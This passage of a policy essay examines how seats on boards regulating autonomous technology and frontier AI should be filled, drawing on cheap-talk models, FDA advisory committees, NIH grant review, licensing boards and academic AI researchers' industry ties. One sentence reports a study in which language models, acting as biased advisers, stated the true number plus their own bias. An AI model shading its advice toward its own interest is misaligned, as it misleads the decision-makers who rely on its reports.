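Discussion among members can make a board's decisions more or less accurate. It gives each member more evidence, and a varied board has more evidence to share than a uniform one. But it also makes members' judgments more alike, so fewer errors cancel out in the vote. A board could ask members to write down their views before and after the discussion, which would at least show whether they had moved towards the evidence or towards the view of the most senior person in the room.

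The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a braking system fails in heavy rain. There may be no correct answer to how much risk the public should accept for cheaper freight, and critics of jury theorems doubt that questions of this kind have one. North Carolina's committee discussed how open the state should be to industry, which is at least partly that sort of question. On such questions, the argument for a particular mix of seats has to rest mainly on whose interests should be represented.

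### What an interested expert will tell a board

The other assumption was honesty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an expert will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. In their model, only the expert knows the facts, and the expert can say anything without penalty because the decision-maker can't check it. In equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing strategy), the expert reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the most informative equilibrium, advice gets better as the two sides' interests get closer.

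In the standard example, the board's ideal rule has a permissiveness between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company engineer knows this value but wants the rule to be more permissive by an amount b, the engineer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its own ideal.

The engineer's reports can't stay completely honest. If the board accepted the engineer's number as true, the engineer would add b to it. The board would learn to subtract b, and the engineer would then add more.

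Rough statements can still be credible, though. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate in *Noisy talk* that with a bias of 0.1, the best the two can do is split the range at 0.3. The engineer says "low" if the truth is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The board then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants a rule of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Below 0.3, the engineer prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and has no reason to lie.

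Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formula. The largest possible number of ranges is

N(b) = −½ + ½ × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Each range is 4b longer than the one before it, and the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. These lengths determine the last column of the table, which compares the board's average squared error after the advice with its error without advice.

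| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Error left after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 100% |

Advice quickly becomes less informative as the expert's ideal moves away from the board's, and it conveys nothing once the two are a quarter of the scale apart. Even useful advice only narrows the answer to a range, and the ranges are widest in the direction the expert leans. The board therefore learns less when a company engineer says that a permissive rule would be fine than when the same engineer admits that a strict one is needed.

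The model probably underestimates how much people reveal. In a review of earlier work, Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that human advisers in laboratory versions of the game reveal less as interests diverge, but often more than the theory predicts. When they tested eight language models as advisers, the models typically stated the true number plus their bias, which a reader who knows the bias can subtract. A company's employee has more at stake than a laboratory volunteer, so these results may not carry over to a board.

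Real boards can also be better or worse informed than the model's board. A board that can demand test logs doesn't have to rely on claims it can't verify. But the model assumes that the expert knows the truth and that the board knows the expert's bias. The first assumption fails when a lobbyist fills the industry seat and has only the company's summary to go on. The second fails when the holder of an academic seat has a consulting contract that no other board member knows about.

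A board can also get better advice by committing in advance to how it will use it. Blume and colleagues describe a result by other economists in which the decision-maker does better by committing to let an arbitrator decide based on the expert's messages. A board could do something similar by announcing, before it hears from the company, what restriction would follow from each answer. It would have to keep to those restrictions even if it later preferred different ones, which an advisory committee can't promise to do.

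### Two experts with opposite interests

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan model a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. Consulting both never helps if they lean in the same direction, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, a single round doesn't bring out everything the experts know, though an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can.

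When a carmaker's engineer overstates how safe a vehicle is, an engineer who wants tighter rules gains by correcting the claim, while another carmaker's engineer gains little.

Kansas's eight industry seats look less useful in this light, because all eight holders probably lean the same way on how permissive the state should be. Unlike the two experts in the model, who know the same facts, they may still know different things, since a truck maker and a ride-hailing company run different vehicles. Companies also have opposing interests on some matters, such as a technical standard that suits one firm's sensors and not another's. A board could get honest debate from its industry members on those matters, but very little on whether the whole industry needs stricter rules.

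Labour members bring an opposing interest to the board, but they often know less than the developer about the technology. The Teamsters fought driverless vehicles in Kansas, yet a union can't correct a false claim about software its members have never examined. The problem is worse for frontier AI, where the developer may be the only party that has seen the internal test results. Seating a critic opposite the developer then gives the board two opposed interests but only one informed expert, and the benefit in the model arises under different conditions.

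*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding advisers, or improving outside information, leads the advisers to reveal less and leaves the decision-maker worse off. The economist Robert Dur finds that competition among political advisers makes them less willing to produce information. Dur also finds that a policymaker would rather have a political adviser who isn't too biased than a private consultant who costs the same.

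### Paid advocates

Someone often has to gather the information a board needs, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that experts already have it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue for paying separate people to make the case for each side when a board can't observe how hard an investigator worked and can base rewards only on the resulting decision.

Suppose a board may loosen a rule, tighten it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for either change takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. If evidence turns up for both changes, it cancels out and the rule stays the same, as it does when nobody finds any. Suppose also that a single investigator earns a reward whenever the rule changes. After finding evidence for loosening the rule, the investigator could lose the reward by also finding evidence for tightening it.

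Searching one side earns the reward with probability 0.3, and searching both earns it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 to the chance of a reward, so if each search costs 1, the reward must be at least 1/0.12, or 8.33, to make the second one worthwhile. The expected payment is then 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5, while the two searches cost 2.

Two advocates could instead search one side each, with each paid only if the decision goes that advocate's way. An advocate wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a reward of 1/0.21, or 4.76, covers the effort. The expected total payment is 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward tied to the decision would get a single investigator to search both sides, but two advocates would still search them.

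This is a good argument for partisan members, as long as each side has one. The US vaccine commission, which includes attorneys from both sides of injury claims, comes fairly close to this balance, but most boards for autonomous technologies don't. A company pays its government affairs staff to attend, while cyclists and disabled passengers usually send volunteers or someone from a small charity. The board then hears a well-researched case from one side and may take the other side's thin case as a sign that its position is weak.

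Advocates can also hide evidence that hurts their side, and an opponent can make up for this only by finding the same evidence independently. A lawyer for road crash victims can start with police reports and the injured people themselves. But paying an advocate to argue against releasing an AI model would make little difference unless the advocate also had access to the model and the developer's test records.

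## Members tied to the industry

The main argument for industry seats is that a company's engineers already have access to its AI models, which an advocate needs in order to argue against a model's release. Company staff can also warn a board that a draft rule won't work, perhaps because it requires a measurement that nobody can yet make. A company that helped write a rule may also be more willing to follow it.

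Keeping people with industry ties off a board can deprive it of expertise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once held a committee meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, commentators inside and outside the agency have warned that strict exclusion could weaken the FDA's decisions.

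Researchers have tested parts of this case by studying drug committees and grant panels. Their work provides a good deal of evidence about knowledge and bias but none about compliance, so the third argument is plausible but untested.

### How FDA advisers with company ties vote

The FDA's drug committees are advisory. Most of their voting members are academic experts, many of whom also earn money from drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) draws on the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict.

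Only 76 of the meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Lurie and colleagues recounted those votes without the members who had conflicts, and the outcome did not change at any meeting. The vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four.

Part of the 31-to-eight split, which looks like evidence of bias, arises because the researchers measured margins in number of votes. If three of the 12 people in a 12–0 vote have conflicts, removing them cuts the drug's margin from 12 to nine, even if all 12 judged the evidence in the same way. Up to half of the votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour of the drug.

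A second analysis avoided the problem by leaving out unanimous meetings and comparing members within the same meeting. Those with any conflict were 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). The article describes this as a 10% higher chance that the meeting would favour the drug, but the calculation compares individual votes. Oddly, the effect was strongest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. The researchers had only 11 meetings for studying ties to the drug's own maker, and could not tell whether those ties had an effect in either direction. They suggest that taking money from any drug company may go with a friendly attitude to the whole industry, or that the FDA had screened ties to the drug's maker more strictly.

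The unchanged outcomes don't prove that the FDA's conflict rules worked, although the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that the agency's supporters took them that way. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, just outside the study period, members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. A recount also can't show what the members with conflicts said in the discussion, or how their replacements would have voted.

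The FDA then paid for a larger study, in which the contractor ERG drew on Lurie's original data. It found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, did find one in 15 years of records covering 1,379 members, 379 meetings and 15,739 individual votes. The larger sample allowed Pham-Kanter to separate members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

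The table gives odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of a member who has no ties. The last column converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
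| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

FDA advisory committee members who owned part of a product's sponsor, or gave paid talks for that sponsor alone, were more likely to vote in its favour, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014). Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

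Chance could easily explain the difference between the second and third rows. If the two estimates are independent, the p-values imply that the difference is slightly smaller than its standard error. The rows are therefore weak evidence for the natural reading, that an expert paid by several companies depends on none of them. The advisory board result is much larger, but even there money may not be the cause, because a company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its drug.

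Both studies also depend on what members disclosed. The FDA's form asked about consulting and speaking in the previous 12 months, so older relationships could go unrecorded. *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Hayes and Prasad, 2018) cites a later analysis of 385 meetings with few active conflicts, in which 27% of the meetings had a voting member with a past financial tie.

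Most of the FDA's experts with industry ties leaned only modestly towards the sponsor, whereas in the nine-member example, industry members always approve. These experts were also not company employees. Lurie and colleagues left the FDA's industry representatives out of their analysis because those members cannot vote.

### The industry representative without a vote

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 requires an industry member on each advisory panel, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*. The member takes part but doesn't vote, and is supposed to represent the industry as a whole rather than an employer, according to BioPharma Dive. The company whose drug is under review makes its own case, usually with a presentation and a team of employees and consultants. The industry member is therefore most useful on matters that affect every company,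 such as whether a trial the panel wants is practical.

In April 2025 the FDA announced that employees of the companies it regulates would no longer serve as committee members except where a statute requires it. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the scientific evaluation of new products should be independent. Because the 1997 law requires most industry seats and their holders cannot vote, pharmaphorum expected little practical effect. Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views.

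The agency also promised patients and caregivers a larger role. However, replacing company employees with patients does not necessarily remove company money. In Lurie's sample, patient groups disclosed funding from a company with a stake in the meeting 32 times, and sponsors had paid to fly in public speakers 47 times. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has focused less on such ties than on those of its scientific members.

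Under Makary, the committees' future became a bigger question than their industry seats. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from expert votes on individual drugs. The FDA also used ad hoc expert panels. Two scholars questioned whether replacing the committees with such panels was lawful under FACA, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The cancer drugs committee did not meet between July 2025 and April 2026.

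Makary left the FDA in May 2026 (Al-Faruque, *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*, 2026). By July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had restored the routine use of committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). A ban on company employees does not cover other ties to industry. Shortly before the panel on compounded drugs was due to consider peptides, BioCentury counted seven members with ties to peptide businesses.

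The ban remained in place after Makary left. In August 2026 the FDA renewed the cancer committee for two years, on terms set out in *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026). The committee has at least 13 voting members. It can include a company employee only if it expects to deal with a matter for which a statute requires an industry representative. Even then, the commissioner decides case by case whether to invite that member to a meeting.

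Withholding the vote from industry members can decide a result. In May 2025 the cancer committee voted 5–4 that the benefits of a bladder cancer treatment did not outweigh its risks for the patients in question. One more vote for the treatment would have produced a tie.

The FDA also has a Digital Health Advisory Committee, which discussed medical devices that use generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024 and was still on the agency's list of committees in August 2026. The renewal notice doesn't set out that committee's seats, but under it the cancer committee gains one non-voting member for industry and another for consumers when it acts as a medical device panel. If the digital committee works the same way, its industry member would find it hard to represent the whole industry. Many companies that sell AI devices may rely on models from other developers, and the two groups would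 probably disagree about who should test the model and who is liable when it fails.

### Grant reviewers who favour their own field

The FDA studies can't distinguish bias from better knowledge. A member who has advised a drug's maker may vote for the drug because of the money or because they know the data better. A researcher needs to know whether the decisions turned out well to tell the two apart.

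Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, did this for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score other scientists' proposals. The sample contained 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of which won funding. The reviewers had an intellectual stake, unlike an FDA adviser with a consulting contract. NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, but nothing stopped reviewers from favouring work close to their own.

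Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. Applicants for these large grants have usually done much of the research before they apply, and they often publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li therefore matched each application's title to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have funded them. Li then counted the citations those papers later received.

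Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, however, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with merit. Each committee has permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times, but permanent members assess more applications and have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

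In simplified form, the equation was

chance of funding = a + b × related + c × quality + d × (related × quality).

If reviewers merely favour their own area, related applicants do better at every level of quality, and b is positive. If reviewers know more about their own area, good related applications do better and weak ones do worse, so funding follows quality more closely for related applicants, and d is positive.

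Li found that each additional permanent member with related work raised an applicant's chance of funding, which averaged 21.4%, by about 0.5 percentage points through bias alone. A proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better would bring the same gain. But committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when an influential member knew the area. An extra 100 citations' worth of quality raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants whose work was related to a permanent member's, compared with 0.67 points for other applicants.

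Li then estimated what the NIH would have funded if permanent members' related work had made no difference. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The loss is around 3% in the published version of the paper, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In that version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li makes the modest claim that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

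The estimate removes the effect of related reviewers without replacing those reviewers, so it doesn't quite forecast what a ban would do. It also measures research quality by citations. If established scientists attract citations because they are established, favouritism towards them will look like good judgment. Closeness doesn't always produce favouritism, either. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions a blinded experiment in which reviewers intellectually closer to an applicant gave harsher evaluations. Li also worries that a clubby field may deter newcomers from applying, an effect the estimate leaves out.

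Committees differed in how strongly they favored better applications, and these differences were much larger than the effect of related members. This less noticed result may matter more to anyone designing a board. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to win funding. At a committee three-quarters of the way up the ranking, the figure was 13%, and in roughly the bottom quarter, better applications did slightly worse. Ignoring related reviewers would have lowered the median only to 4.7%. Li's data do not explain most of the differences between committees.

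### Boards run by the people they license

People from the regulated field often hold most of the votes on state licensing boards, which decide who may work as a dentist, an accountant or a hairdresser. Most of these boards can also write rules. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined the statutes behind all 1,790 such boards in the United States and found that 1,515 (85%) must have a majority of members who hold a licence from the board and currently practise. The figure falls to 69% if everyone counted towards the majority must hold the same kind of licence, so that dentists and dental hygienists, for example, are separate groups.

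Practitioners have even more control in practice. Allensworth read minutes from over 80 boards and found that empty seats were disproportionately public members' seats. The law does not give practitioners a majority on New Jersey's court reporting board, but they were the majority at every decision from 2014 onwards. At several meetings only two members turned up, both court reporters. Professional associations also influence who gets a seat. *Choosing The Gatekeepers* (2022), by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules, lists 96 cases in 23 states in which associations choose the pool of candidates.

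The best-known evidence of how practitioners use their board seats is a dispute over teeth whitening, which the US Supreme Court decided in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). North Carolina law required six of the dental board's eight members to be practising dentists. When other businesses began to whiten teeth for less, dentists complained to the board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering the businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The state's dentistry law didn't mention teeth whitening, but the businesses stopped offering it.

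The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused the board of illegally shutting out competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally immune from federal competition law. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Nobody in the state government had approved the campaign against the teeth whiteners.

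The Court reasoned that people who make their living in a market can sincerely mistake their own interests for the public's, even when their board is called a state agency. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A supervisor must therefore review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not work in the market. It isn't enough that an official might step in. North Carolina objected that the ruling would discourage dedicated people from serving. The Court answered that states could protect board members by supervising them properly or by paying their legal costs.

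The case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, because dentists complained, the board sent letters and the whiteners left, each step following directly from the last. It still can't show whether a board of non-dentists would have acted differently, since some of them might also have been concerned about the bleach.

The ruling gave states a reason to change their boards, but it required only supervision. Within about two years, licensing boards faced over a dozen lawsuits, including one over a Texas medical rule that obstructed telemedicine. According to Reason's *Occupational Licensing*, an opinion piece, most states still left practitioners in control, and Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota added dentists to their dental boards.

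### A field with a handful of developers

Few of these numbers apply directly to frontier AI. The FDA's advisers and the NIH's reviewers were mostly academics, who would have kept their jobs if a drug or a proposal failed. A developer's employee depends on one company for a salary and often for shares whose value could change with the board's decision. This is closer to Pham-Kanter's sponsor-only ties than to ties with several firms, and it is a stronger tie than consulting. The drug studies therefore probably understate how strongly such a member would favor their employer.

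Choosing experts with ties to several developers would help only with some decisions. They might have little reason to favour one company's model, but they would probably lean the same way as Kansas's eight industry members on rules for the whole industry.

Li's finding that knowledge slightly outweighed favouritism also depends on conditions that don't hold in AI. Li observed 18,916 reviewers, so the NIH had many people to choose from, and none of them stood to gain large sums from a stranger's grant. Frontier AI has fewer outsiders with comparable knowledge, and its insiders have far more to gain, so both the benefit of insiders' knowledge and the harm from their favouritism would be larger. Nobody has measured which would increase more. In Li's model, as in the Crawford and Sobel model it builds on, an expert's advice becomes useless when the expert is too biased.

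The FDA can do without an industry vote because drug companies must submit trial data to win approval, and FDA staff analyse the data before a committee meets. A board with no power to see a developer's test results would lose much more by excluding the developer's engineers. They could still inform the board without voting, as in the nine-member example.

The Supreme Court's reasoning applies best to AI, since it concerns who controls a board rather than how a particular profession behaves. It also covers a danger that the drug studies don't, the barriers against new rivals that Stigler described. A few large developers with a majority on a board that grants approvals could create such a barrier by requiring safety tests that only they can afford. Some of those tests might be worth having, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The Court's remedy has the same weakness in AI, because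 an official can't review the substance of a decision without understanding it.

Voting records are unlikely to settle how biased members of AI boards are. Pham-Kanter needed 15,739 votes to detect a moderate lean towards sponsors. A nine-member board that voted on ten models a year would take about 175 years to produce that many, so whoever writes its rules will have to decide about industry votes without that evidence.

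## Academic members and conflict-of-interest rules

A board that wants fewer company employees can give their seats to professors, whose university salaries don't depend on whether a model gets approved. But many AI professors rely on the companies for research money, computing power or their next job. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines any academic who also has a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest, because the affiliation tends to make that person's judgment less reliable. The definition doesn't imply that the academic acts on the conflict, so a rule can keep a professor away from a decision without accusing them of anything.

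### How professors come to depend on companies

Company grants pay for students and equipment, and a professor whose grant is about to run out will usually want another. These grants can shape a field even if no recipient changes their views. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, point out that a company may support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce results it likes. Scientists writing in Tech Policy Press also complained that OpenAI's grants for research on AI and mental health were too small for their stated purpose, since good work on such harms needs large samples and a sequence of studies.

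Some professors work for the companies directly. Before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, according to Fortune (2025). Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 US AI researchers to census employment records. They found that AI academics had earned a growing share of their income from second jobs since about 2017. The true share is probably higher, because the records leave out most consulting fees.

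Shares in a company create a stronger interest, since a single rule can change their value. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an AI policy article with 17 authors didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of them, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of Databricks and Together.ai.

Academics can also be tied to companies through computing power, which is less visible. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so its respondents may not be representative. Companies can fill the gap through joint projects and internships, which *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence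 Research* (2024) lists as ways to get access to the internal computing clusters of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. A professor can spend a company's cloud credits only on that company's platform, whereas a donated GPU runs any model, as *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) notes.

Public computing could make academics less dependent on developers. A US pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*), and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to plan and run a permanent version. But professors would still need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models or internal test results, and may hesitate to annoy the developer as a result.

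The prospect of a future job in industry can also create a conflict of interest for academic members. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities, according to Akcigit and colleagues (both in 2015 dollars). The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and reached 6.6% among those under 40. At annual rates of 3.4% and 6.6%, about 16% of academic members would leave during a five-year term, and 29% of those under 40. These figures are probably too high for established professors, because the sample includes doctoral students and counts any employer outside higher education as industry.

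The publications that qualify someone for an AI board also attract job offers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. Companies have started hiring in other disciplines too. Within a few months of May 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. A board looking for an independent labour economist now has to compete with these companies.

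### How common the ties are

The widest count of individual professors' industry ties is several years old. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. They often give percentages of only those professors whose funding they could establish, which leaves out nearly half of the 267. The table adds the lowest and highest possible shares, calculated by counting none or all of the unknown cases.

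| Professors and type of tie | Share of known cases | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267, grant or award as faculty | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| All 267, any financial tie | 84% | 47% | 91% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics, grant or award as faculty | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics, any financial tie | 97% | 65% | 98% |

"Any financial tie" is a broad category that includes a student internship or a doctoral fellowship from decades ago, which few conflict rules would count. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so the figures may not hold at other universities.

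Counting papers rather than professors gives a much lower number. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funders. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%. Both counts can be right, since a professor with one company grant may publish dozens of papers without it. The professor's ties matter more to a board than the paper's. Both counts end before most of the spending that followed ChatGPT.

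Acknowledgments leave out a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured the gap in social media research, a neighbouring field in which academics also depend on companies for data. They checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of employment, funding and collaboration with Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They found that 49% of the papers had a tie that should have been disclosed under the journals' own rules, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Even the public records were incomplete. They covered only 14% of the years in which, according to academic editors' CVs, a company had funded an editor.

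In the same study, the researchers could find a company tie for only 21% of the 1,210 authors, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Independent academics are therefore available to fill a seat, but they are less well known. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so an appointing authority that picks the best-known names will tend to pick people with company links.

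### What each rule catches and misses

Disclosure is the lightest rule. It lets colleagues discount a member's advice, but it doesn't remove the bias. FDA advisers' disclosed ties were still associated with more favourable votes. Disclosure also fails when nobody checks the forms. Of the 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Some fields are only now adopting the practice. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (July 2026) reported on a petition by philosophers, whose discipline had little contact with industry for a long time.

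A waiver lets someone with a known conflict serve anyway. Under US law, the official who appoints an expert to an advisory committee can certify in writing that the need for the expert's services outweighs the potential conflict. That would have allowed the FDA to seat its conflicted cardiologist. But the official who grants the waiver also has a seat to fill, and waivers can become routine in a field where most experts have ties.

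Recusal works well when a board is judging the product of a company that a member has ties to, but badly when the board is setting general rules. A professor with shares in Google would have to withdraw from every decision about frontier AI, and so would be of little use as a member. Recusal also depends on someone enforcing it. Journals expect editors to step aside from their collaborators' work, yet among the social media papers that went to editors with industry ties, 11% came from the editor's recent co-authors.

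A ban on financial interests rules out shares, fees and sometimes grants. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a ban. These bans don't cover a professor who borrows a company's computers or hopes to work there. They also give a lot of power to whoever defines a financial interest.

A waiting period stops people from moving straight between a company and the board. A waiting period after service also makes a future job a weaker reward for a favourable vote. However, waiting periods would deter people from serving, since a top AI researcher who had to spend an extra year at a university could give up about $1.5 million.

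Full-time service stops members from drawing a company salary while they sit on the board, but it doesn't address where they worked before or will work next. It also costs more, and members' technical knowledge can quickly go out of date in a field that changes as fast as AI.

A cap on practitioners lets a board include some of them for their practical knowledge but prevents them from holding a majority. Its weakness is that the definition of a practitioner may not cover a professor who works two days a week at an AI lab.

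### The EPA's ban on its own grantees

On 31 October 2017, Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone with a current EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government grantees. It also called for more members from those governments, a wider geographical spread and regular rotation (GAO, *EPA Advisory Committees*, 2019).

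Pruitt argued that scientists who depend on an agency's grants can't give it independent advice. The EPA said that members of three of its committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years while serving. Pruitt also thought the panels failed to represent the whole country or the industries that the EPA regulates, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2019). At a House hearing in 2019, the Republican congressman Ralph Norman objected to a panel that drew over three-quarters of its members from a single group, academics, according to AIP's *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee*.

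Thomas Burke, a public health professor and former EPA science adviser, replied that the ban shut out leading researchers in the fields the agency needed, because they were the ones who won competitive grants. Burke also told the hearing that if a grant was disqualifying, an industry salary should be too, according to Courthouse News. This seems the better argument. An EPA grant might make a scientist reluctant to criticise the agency, but a salary from a regulated company gives its employee a direct interest in weaker rules, and the directive covered only grants.

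The share of academics on the EPA's science panels fell from 77% in January 2017 to 55% in March 2018, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. It had stayed at about 82% over the equivalent period after President Obama took office in 2009. Daily Herald's *GAO: EPA skirted procedures in overhaul of science boards* gives different figures for "scientists", a drop of 27% on the Science Advisory Board and 45% on the Board of Scientific Counselors, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages or percentage points.

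The ban can't account for all of this. Pruitt had already declined to renew several advisers in spring 2017, and the directive's other goals also favoured non-academics. The effect was concentrated in a few committees. GAO compared the composition, regional spread and turnover of 18 EPA committees and found no notable change in 14.

The EPA was lax about ordinary conflict checks. GAO examined 74 disclosure forms and found that no ethics official had signed off on 17 of them. The files for 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee lacked the staff's reasons for recommending members.

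District courts dismissed two challenges to the ban in early 2019, but the EPA lost in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had given no adequate reason for the ban, and later struck it down. In April, in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not explained why it was departing from existing federal ethics rules, which allowed grantees to serve. Neither court said that an agency could never bar its grantees. The EPA chose not to appeal.

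The panels' membership remained unsettled after the ban ended. In March 2021 Michael Regan, the EPA administrator under Biden, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and appointed new ones. In January 2025 the second Trump administration again dismissed the members of both.

The clean air committee is an unusual example of how membership can affect advice, because different members considered the same question. In October 2018 the EPA disbanded a specialist panel that was helping the committee review the limits on fine particles in the air. In late 2019 most of the committee's members advised keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The disbanded specialists had met on their own that autumn, reviewed the same evidence and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The EPA kept the limit at 12. In 2022 the committee's new members agreed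 that 12 was too high, and in 2024 the EPA lowered it to 9.

The advice clearly depended on who gave it. The final rule may not have, since each administration chose its own advisers.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. It combined federal officials with part-time members from outside government, several of whom kept senior jobs at technology companies. They had to report every asset and source of income to DHS, and ethics lawyers checked each member for conflicts before a new review.

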